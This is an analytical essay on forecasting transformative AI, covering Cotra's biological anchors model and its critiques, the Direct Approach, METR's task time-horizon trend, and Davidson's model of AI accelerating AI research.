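Multiplying the three numbers gives 2 × 10^35 FLOP, while Cotra's own median for this anchor is 3 × 10^34. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a summary posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), used only 10^13 data points, which gives 3 × 10^33. Shah suspected his total was low because he had multiplied single middle values, while Cotra had used whole probability distributions. A factor of ten either way is small next to the other uncertainties.

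The fourth step soon looked out of date, because Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, published in 2022, would give 6 × 10^15 data points, nine times as many. A reader of Cotra's later post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* counted this as a major update against the neural network anchors. That follows only if the model has to be as big as a brain. If it only has to perform well enough, a better balance between size and data reduces the compute needed to train it.

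### Horizon length

Horizon length is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback on every word, so its horizon is about a second. A model learning to run research projects might have to work for months before anyone could judge the result, so each data point would take months of computation. With the same model and the same number of data points, a horizon 1,000 times longer takes 1,000 times as much compute.

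Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. The argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly AI systems learn. Professional players master the video game StarCraft in a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years of play. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. Developers would probably have to train for that ability directly by giving the model many examples of learning something new, a method called meta-learning. Evolution selected animals for learning ability over generations that lasted months or years, so the natural horizon for this training might also be months or years.

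There are also several ways to shorten the training horizon. People can reward a promising step without waiting for the final outcome, and a long task may break down into short pieces of reasoning. Skills from short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 beat strong players in matches of about 20 minutes, although its training horizon was only about two minutes. Shah added that even if one data point takes a scientist a full working year, that is only 2,000 hours, or 7 million seconds, near the bottom of Cotra's long range.

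A real training run would mix short and long tasks. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to horizons of 32 years. With a share of 80 percent, the average horizon is 15 minutes. Lowering the share to 20 percent raises the average to 4.4 years and multiplies the training compute by about 150,000. In 2020, nobody had the evidence to settle which share was closer to the truth.

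### The other anchors and the weights

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, because AI systems learn less efficiently than children, who may also be born with useful instincts. Jacob Cannell's target of 10^25 FLOP is a version of this anchor with a much smaller adjustment. Cotra's result, 10^27 FLOP, implied that a company might already have been able to train a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Since no company had, Cotra reduced the probability of the lowest totals, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

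For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time during the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, and that each had the nervous system of a tiny worm and performed 10^4 FLOP/s. That makes 10^41 FLOP in total. Worms are so numerous that their nervous systems together compute about as much as all human brains do today. Cotra thought developers could avoid much of evolution's waste. By her estimate, all of AlphaStar's training used less computation than those animals performed in one second.

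The genome anchor keeps the speed of the brain and a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She also calculated that if this anchor were right, training a model to learn new video games as quickly as people do would cost only about $2 million, yet nobody had produced such a model.

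| Anchor | Horizon | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | – | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | – | 10^41 | 10% |
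| None of these is enough | – | higher | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the least computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She gave the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough, in which case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. She could see how someone might defend giving this possibility 25 percent, but not 50.

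The weights are judgments, and reviewers disagreed with them. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* describes an April 2020 review in which the economist David Roodman mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Cotra had reduced the weight on low totals because AI was not yet transforming the economy, but had not reduced the weight on high totals because AI was progressing so fast. He wrote that the recent boom was smaller than one would expect if AGI were one order of magnitude away, but much bigger than if it were fifteen away. Cotra answered that her low weights on the long-horizon and evolution anchors already reflected this.

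### From the requirement to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought roughly 10^17 FLOP of training, so the medium-horizon model would have cost about $300,000 trillion. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives a similar figure of about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- The computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years.
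- The cost of the largest training run would rise from a few million dollars to $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years until 2040. After that, its limit would be 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy, comparable to what the United States spent on the Apollo program.
- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, up to a maximum saving that depended on the anchor.

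A simplified version of the model starts in 2025, when a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP and $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, the medium-horizon anchor falls from 3 × 10^34 to about 9.5 × 10^33 FLOP by 2025, which is 7.4 orders of magnitude more than $1 billion buys. The yearly growth factors are 1.32 for hardware, 1.41 for spending and 1.26 for algorithms, which multiply to 2.35, or 0.37 orders of magnitude a year. Growth from 2025 to 2040 therefore closes 5.6 orders of magnitude of the gap. From 2040 spending grows only 3 percent a year, with the economy, so the remaining 1.8 take nearly eight more years and the model reaches the anchor in 2047.

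The probabilities follow roughly from the weights. By the same calculation, the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP becomes affordable in 2035. The total for 2036 therefore includes nearly all of the lifetime anchor's 5 percent and about half of the short horizon's 20 percent, or about 15 percent. By 2047, the three cheapest anchors contribute up to 35 percent and the medium horizon adds half of its 30 percent, for a total of about 50 percent.

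Cotra's full model, with wide distributions for every anchor, gave a median of 2052 for the year when somebody could afford the training. Transformative AI could come later if developers lacked suitable data or governments intervened, or earlier if somebody found a cheaper route. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050. With inputs she considered aggressive but plausible, the median was 2040, and with conservative ones it was 2090. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) reports that in 2020 she put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at roughly 15 percent.

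Shah put his own numbers into the model and got about 2055. He dropped the genome anchor and favored shorter horizons, which brought the date forward, but he expected less spending and more obstacles. A price of $1 billion for a training run by 2025 seemed "remarkably high" to him, because he thought the whole project would cost $10 billion, about 40 percent of Google's yearly research budget at the time.

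### The 2022 revision and the forecasting tournament

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. According to a table by Epoch AI, she now gave a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly all remote work, especially science. She changed her forecast mainly because she now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so short horizons became more plausible.

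She also raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025, to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used for reference, big companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were getting closer to the chips' peak speed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Its questions covered several quantities close to Cotra's inputs, but not the anchors. Hadshar compares the tournament's forecasts with Cotra's inputs in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

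| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

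With the superforecasters' numbers and Cotra's anchors, the model's median moves to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow slowly. Cotra had estimated what a rich company could afford if it thought a transformative model was within reach, while many superforecasters had taken current costs and multiplied them by a modest factor. Even with their inputs, the model gives a 35 percent chance by 2070, far above the median superforecaster's own estimate of 3.75 percent, which was for a definition that required the world economy to grow 15 percent in a year.

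The forecasts of cost and price went wrong almost immediately. Together, they imply that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would use about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 had nearly reached that by March 2023, and Grok 3 used 14 times the forecast amount in February 2025. Part of the price error arose because the question asked about retail prices. The superforecasters did better on algorithms, expecting faster progress than Cotra did. But their question was only about image recognition, and Cotra expected faster progress on such narrow tasks than toward transformative AI.

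### What went wrong

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander asks why a model with such good premises gave a date that now looks about 20 years too late. He answers that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices but badly wrong on algorithms. She assumed that algorithms improved about 30 percent a year, while later estimates from Epoch AI put the improvement at about 200 percent a year, or threefold.

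Alexander takes the comparison from John Crox, who in 2025 checked the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which adds AI that speeds up AI research. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Crox's update gives 2.5-fold and 12-fold. Cotra's own inputs multiply to about 2.4-fold, so Crox's 2.5 is right and Alexander's 3.6 is a slip. The 3.6 appears earlier in Alexander's review as Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in actual compute. Multiplying it by the threefold gain from algorithms gives the 10.7. The difference between 10.7 and 12 matters much less, and would arise if compute grew fourfold instead of 3.6-fold. The slip makes Cotra's error look smaller than it was. On a logarithmic scale, 10.7-fold growth is nearly three times as fast as 2.4-fold, but less than twice as fast as 3.6-fold.

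The simplified model shows how the error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress affected the dates. The last column changes only that rate, to threefold a year from 2020 on, and ignores Cotra's limits on how much compute better algorithms can save in total.

| Anchor | Date with Cotra's rates | Date with faster algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2027 | already passed |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2027 |
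| Genome | 2043 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2047 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2062 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 2075 | 2041 |

The medium-horizon date comes 15 years earlier. Faster algorithms also bring the anchors closer together, which supports Alexander's remark that the choice between horizons matters less than the rate of algorithmic progress. The last rows are the least believable, since by 2041 algorithms would have to be ten billion times as efficient as in 2020.

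If compute also grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025, the medium-horizon date becomes 2030, the same year Crox got by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. With that compute growth but Cotra's rate for algorithms, it would be 2036. So Cotra's compute growth was further from Epoch AI's figure than the review suggests.

So far, though, the size of the largest known training run has followed Cotra's forecast closely. Her 2020 inputs imply about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and about 10^27 in the autumn of 2026. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and training GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10^26. The match is partly luck, because she overestimated spending and underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. At her revised 2022 price, Grok 4's computation would have cost about $130 million, not $1 billion.

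Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for matching AlexNet, and on a survey of six other areas where halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened the halving time because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for a transformative model. Without that adjustment, the 16-month figure gives a medium-horizon date of 2038. More than half of the 15-year error therefore comes from her adjustment, and the rest from the choice of data.

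Alexander's explanation is that progress is faster at the frontier than on an easy target like AlexNet's accuracy, where the simple improvements had already been made. This is doubtful for image recognition, because a more demanding target gave almost the same rate. But Hernandez and Brown found much faster progress in translation, so progress may simply have been faster in language than in image recognition.

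The faster rate is uncertain. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, Astra's training was equivalent to about 8 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, well past the lifetime anchor and about one order of magnitude short of the short-horizon anchor. If the true rate is between 1.5-fold and tenfold a year, the equivalent is between 10^28 and 10^33 FLOP. It is therefore still hard to say which anchors developers have passed.

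Alexander also argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is approaching tasks that take a day. But this confuses the length of the tasks a finished model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the time between pieces of feedback in training. Developers have trained their models largely to predict the next token, which is about the shortest possible horizon, and the models can now do work that takes people hours. If anything, this suggests that short-horizon training carries over to long tasks, though recent models have also trained on longer ones.

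### Yudkowsky: the anchors are irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the whole method in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one uses can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation obsolete. Alexander compares this to the invention of the airplane. Nobody could build one in 1900, but people could by 1920, and a steady trend in efficiency would not have captured the change.

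Cotra had tried to show that her method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky was unmoved and predicted that somebody would publish another such estimate, with AGI 30 years away, two years before the end of the world. A stable date shows that the inputs have followed their assumed trends, but it is not evidence that the target is right.

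In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking claims the report did not make. He defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. If brute force would be enough by mid-century, a cleverer method could only make AGI arrive sooner. This is a good answer to the argument from new methods, but it also means that 2050 should have been a late date in the forecast, and Cotra used it as her median.

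So far no new method has made the calculation obsolete. Reasoning models come closest, but their estimated tenfold gain covers only one of the eleven orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor. Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than his reasons for it. He expected AI well before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed early or because something would replace it, and deep learning has progressed much faster than Cotra's model implied. The anchors' relevance is still an open question because nobody has trained an AGI whose compute could be compared with them.

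### nostalgebraist: one or two inputs decide the result

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model, despite its detail, depended mostly on one assumption, that Moore's Law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, even a very wasteful method eventually becomes affordable. He added in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

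Alexander replies that every forecast assumes something, and that working out the date is still useful if we assume hardware will improve. But the criticism was fair for the model as Cotra published it. If hardware stops improving in 2025 and her other rates stay the same, the medium-horizon date moves from 2047 to the early 2070s. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same halt in hardware progress moves the date only from 2032 to 2033. Moore's Law seemed crucial because Cotra's rate for algorithms was so low. Her treatment of algorithms, which nostalgebraist criticized only in passing, turned out to be the more important weakness.

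### Hobbhahn: fixed values make the model overconfident

Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but used single values for hardware prices, spending and, within each anchor, algorithmic progress. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that this made the model overconfident, because the growth rates were uncertain too and could change over time. Cotra had already accepted much of this in 2020, when another researcher raised it. She agreed that the uncertainty about algorithms should be "pretty wide" and called it one of the most important directions for future work.

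For the medium-horizon anchor, algorithmic gains of 1.26-, 1.5-, 3- and 10-fold a year give dates of 2047, 2040, 2032 and 2027, respectively. With the same anchors, a model that treated all four rates as possible would have put far more probability before 2036 than Cotra's 15 percent. She let readers enter their own values, but that helps only if they know which input to doubt. Her 2022 revision changed several inputs, but a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that none of the changes simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

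In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn adapts the biological anchors model and estimates a median date of 2036 for when the compute needed for training becomes available, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 75 percent chance by 2052.

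## Setting the target by what AI systems can already do

Cotra's biological anchors model forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, but not what systems trained with a hundredth of the compute should be able to do, so nobody can check it until somebody has trained an AGI. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) raised this objection in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, and also complained that the model's six anchors spread the compute requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude.

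Recent forecasters have therefore tried to start from how well AI systems perform. Barnett and Besiroglu's method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, extrapolates scaling laws to the point where a model's writing would pass for a person's. The more influential method extrapolates the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

### Writing that passes for a person's

The Direct Approach assumes that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a person's, the model is at least as competent as that person. Suppose a grandmaster has to watch a chess program for 250 moves, on average, before being sure that it isn't another grandmaster. Few games last that long, so the program must play at about grandmaster level. For a language model, the corresponding number is how many tokens an expert has to read before being sure that a person didn't write them.

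The calculation goes as follows:

1. A model's loss consists of a part that no amount of compute removes and a removable part, R. R is also the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets when trying to tell the model's text from human text.
2. To go from even odds to 90 percent confidence, the judge needs log 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. That takes roughly 2.2 / R tokens.
3. People miss much of the evidence. If a human expert learns s times more slowly than the ideal judge, the expert needs k = 2.2 × s / R tokens.
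4. The forecaster chooses the k at which AI would be transformative, solves for R, and uses a scaling law to find the compute that reduces the removable loss to that level.

Barnett and Besiroglu averaged the guesses of Epoch AI's staff for s and k. The middle 70 percent of the resulting distributions runs from about 10 to 290 for s and from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for k, or from the length of a long article to that of a book. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 53 and 21,000, and at those values R must fall to about 0.0056. With the constants from Hoffmann's 2022 study, R is about 1,070 / C^0.1535, so training would take about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

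That is the same as Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor, but the agreement means little because the estimate is so uncertain. R falls so slowly that a model needs about 3 million times as much compute to pass for human over a text ten times as long. If s and k vary independently, the middle 70 percent of estimates for the required compute runs from about 10^27 to 10^42 FLOP. The Direct Approach is easier to explain than the biological anchors, but it is no more precise.

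Experiments could narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time until they are 90 percent sure whether a person or a machine wrote it. Comparing the number of words the volunteers need with the number an ideal judge needs would give s. Finding the right k is harder. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest practicing on games such as chess and Go, where researchers already know how much compute it took to match the best players.

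They call the result a soft upper bound, because a system can excel at Go without playing like a person. Epoch AI's interactive version of the model adds trends in hardware, spending and algorithms, and its default inputs gave a median date of 2036. Epoch AI warned that this date is what extrapolation predicts, not the authors' overall view.

The bound could also be too low. It extends Hoffmann's scaling law more than ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest model in that study. Under that law, training would require about 2 × 10^18 tokens of data, around 100 times the highest estimate of what developers will have by 2030. A finished text also leaves out most of the work behind it. A model could learn to write a convincing scientific paper without being able to do the research, and a judge might have to repeat the experiments to notice.

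Developers have since moved further from imitation by rewarding models for correct answers. This training can make a model much more useful without making it any harder to tell from a person, so the Direct Approach may miss much of the recent progress.

### Timing tasks with people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what models can do by how long the same work takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file from four names, take seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

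Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them, for a total of more than 2,500 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. (For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.) Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's time horizon. β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80 percent success is typically four to six times shorter than at 50 percent. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the model succeeds at 12 percent of tasks ten times as long as its 50 percent horizon.

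The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Across all the leading models, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that the horizon would reach 167 hours, the working time in a month, in mid-2029, with an 80 percent range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. Using only the trend among 2024 and 2025 models gave an estimate of 2027.

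Progress has been closer to the faster trend. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold on the original trend. The best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026) rounds this up to about a working week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

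### How firm the figures are

The growth rate is more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. That would move a forecast by about four months at the recent growth rate and eight months at the original one. The doubling time itself could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, because those tasks would look shorter than they should.

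Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January but still had relatively few that the newest models could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original prediction, although the tasks had changed.

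Adding harder tasks takes a lot of people's time. Timing two people per task on 50 tasks that each take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, more than all the human testing in the 2025 study.

Multiplying the horizon by a given factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the earlier growth may have been easier than it looks on METR's graph. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, between tasks of a day and tasks of a month.

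### From 27 hours to a month

Going from 27 to 167 hours takes log(167 / 27) / log 2 = 2.63 doublings, which is 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 18 months at 207 days per doubling. The table counts from November 20, 2026, when METR published its update. For 80 percent success, it starts from 5.4 hours, a fifth of 27. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Horizon on software tasks | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 207 days |
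|---|---|---|
| One month, 50 percent success | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| One month, 80 percent success | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year, 50 percent success | October 2028 | May 2030 |
| One year, 80 percent success | June 2029 | September 2031 |

Even with the original doubling time, the forecast date for a month-long horizon is now about a year earlier than Kwa and colleagues' central estimate, because models have moved ahead of the old trend. The choice of success rate affects the forecast about as much as the doubling time does. For a year-long horizon, the two doubling times give dates 19 months apart at 50 percent success and 27 months apart at 80 percent.

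### How much of the progress comes from compute

METR plots horizons against each model's release date. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow also needs to know how much of the progress depended on compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated this link. In their model, a system's horizon depends on effective compute, and researchers need compute for experiments to find better algorithms. Horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady rates since the late 2010s. From these facts and assumptions, they derived a simple rule:

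future horizon growth = past horizon growth × future compute growth / past compute growth

The growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers had trained the models in each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute. The horizon rose roughly in proportion to compute to the power 0.454, so ten times as much compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long. On this estimate, the original trend required effective compute to grow about 15-fold a year. Larger training runs supplied a factor of 4.2 and better algorithms a factor of 3.5, so a little over half of the growth came directly from training compute. Much of the rest would have depended on compute indirectly, through experiments.

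Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, under which its compute growth slows after about 2028. This moved the projected date for a month-long horizon at 50 percent success from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent success, the delay was seven years. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because less of the progress they require happens before the slowdown begins.

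The same effect appears in the table above. If compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year at the end of 2029, a doubling time of 207 days becomes about 710 days under the rule. Models then reach the year-long horizon at 80 percent success in late 2035 instead of September 2031. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they reach it before the slowdown, so the date doesn't change.

Whitfill and colleagues had data from only two model families, and the gains from compute seemed to shrink slightly at the highest levels of compute. When they allowed for this, they projected a week-long horizon seven years later than the simple trend did, instead of two years later. That projection already looks too pessimistic, since public models now have horizons close to a week.

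Recent progress does not fit the rule. Horizons have been growing nearly twice as fast as before on a logarithmic scale, but compute has not sped up to match, and growth in the largest known training runs has slowed. If the 0.454 estimate still held, effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year for horizons to grow tenfold a year.

A likelier explanation is that reinforcement learning has improved performance on this kind of task more than the same compute would have in pre-training. Epoch AI found that progress has accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can automatically check answers and reward the right ones. Developers increased this kind of training very quickly from a low base, but they can do so only until it takes up much of their compute. Part of the recent speed is therefore probably temporary, and the doubling time could lengthen even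 if compute growth does not slow. Progress could also be faster than the rule predicts if AI systems began to speed up research without needing more compute, a possibility Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out.

### Work that is hard to check

METR's time-horizon tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Real projects rarely have automatic scoring, and they often involve other people, limited resources and changing circumstances. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of this kind, which they call "messiness". Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate as on the others. This suggests that the gap between messier and cleaner tasks is constant, although even the messier tasks had automatic scoring.

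METR's update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

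Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because developers have no quick way to tell good answers from bad ones. The same problem led Cotra to consider very long training horizons in 2020, and success on checkable tasks does not show that developers have solved it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is already enormous. Naam compared data that OpenAI and Google published on their models' performance on real work inside the companies with horizons at 80 percent success that he inferred from METR's results and Epoch AI's capability index. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he inferred a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

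Part of that last gap probably comes from the inference. METR's own figure in November was up to 27 hours at 50 percent success, which suggests only about five hours at 80 percent. That would still leave a large gap, around 27-fold. Some tasks inside a company may also be impossible for anyone, whereas METR can usually confirm that a person has completed its tasks.

A forecast depends most on whether the gap is growing. If the horizon on real work is always 30 times shorter, models need another 4.9 doublings to reach a given horizon on it. That adds about 18 months at the recent rate or 2.8 years at the original one. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, adding a fixed delay will not be enough, and a forecaster would have to extrapolate the slower trend separately, but four months is too short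 to establish that trend.

### Why a month-long horizon need not be AGI

Kwa and colleagues took the one-month milestone partly from the researcher Richard Ngo, who defined a "1-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people when they have a month for each task. They also noted that a new employee often starts to be useful after about a month. But Ngo's definition covers all kinds of work, and they stressed that their forecast was only about software.

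The people METR timed were also new to each project. In a small experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, and the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If that ratio held for longer tasks, an experienced employee could do an outsider's month of work in about 9 to 33 hours. A model with a one-month horizon might therefore be unable to replace that employee for a week.

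A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most jobs. If a year-long project had 12 month-long stages, each depending on the one before, a model with a 50 percent chance of completing each stage would finish the project about once in 4,000 attempts. People or other AI systems could catch many failures, but only those they can recognize.

AGI also requires far more than software skills. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, forecasts of a distant AGI will need revising. That seems a better use of the milestone than treating it as the arrival of AGI.

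It could still bring AGI closer, because much of AI research is software work. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, bases its current forecasting model on METR's trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

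## Adding AI that speeds up AI research

Extending METR's trend in a straight line assumes that AI research will continue at its past pace. Research may go faster than that, because AI systems can already do some of it. If they speed up the search for better algorithms, effective compute grows faster, and AGI arrives earlier than a constant growth rate implies.

### The loop and what slows it

The feedback works like this:

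1. Researchers hand tasks such as writing code and running experiments to an AI model, so they finish more research each month.
2. They find better algorithms sooner, and the next model gains more ability from the same training compute.
3. That model can take over more of the tasks. Better algorithms may also let the company run more copies of it on the same chips.
4. Research speeds up again, so the following model comes sooner.

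Whether progress keeps accelerating depends first on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth models often describe this with the equation

growth rate of efficiency = constant × research effort / efficiency^(1/r)

Here efficiency means algorithmic efficiency, and r measures the returns to research. If research effort grows steadily, each doubling of effort eventually brings r doublings of efficiency. For example, if r is 1.25 and effort grows 2.4-fold a year, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

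Suppose AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to efficiency because the same chips can do more AI work. If r is 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer, so progress keeps slowing unless the company adds chips.

Experiments also need computing power. If research effort depends equally on labor and on compute for experiments, and the company's compute stays fixed, then each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last, even with r at 1.25. Progress would accelerate without more chips only if r exceeded 2.

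Tasks that only people can do also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most five times as fast. This limit disappears once AI can do everything, so models of the loop tend to show small effects for years and then a sudden jump.

### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Tom Davidson's 2023 model quantifies this feedback loop. It sets its compute requirement in the same way as Cotra's biological anchors, and puts it at 10^36 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, to train AI that could do every task in the economy. It also models partial automation before that point. It divides work into many tasks, weights each by what people earned from it in 2020, and lets AI do more of them as effective compute rises. A task counts as automated when using AI for it would be profitable and organizations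 could make the switch within a year.

In Davidson's central estimate, going from automating 1 percent of tasks to automating 20 percent takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20 to 100 percent takes another four. Davidson based these figures on seven considerations, including how ability varies with the size of AI models and of animals' brains. On the way to full automation, investors realize how much money AI could make and spend far more on it, while AI does a growing share of the research on algorithms and chips.

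The model's original date for full automation was about 2040. Effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year at first, and at that rate it would have risen from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022 to 10^36 FLOP in 2049. Extra investment and automated research therefore brought the date forward by about nine years.

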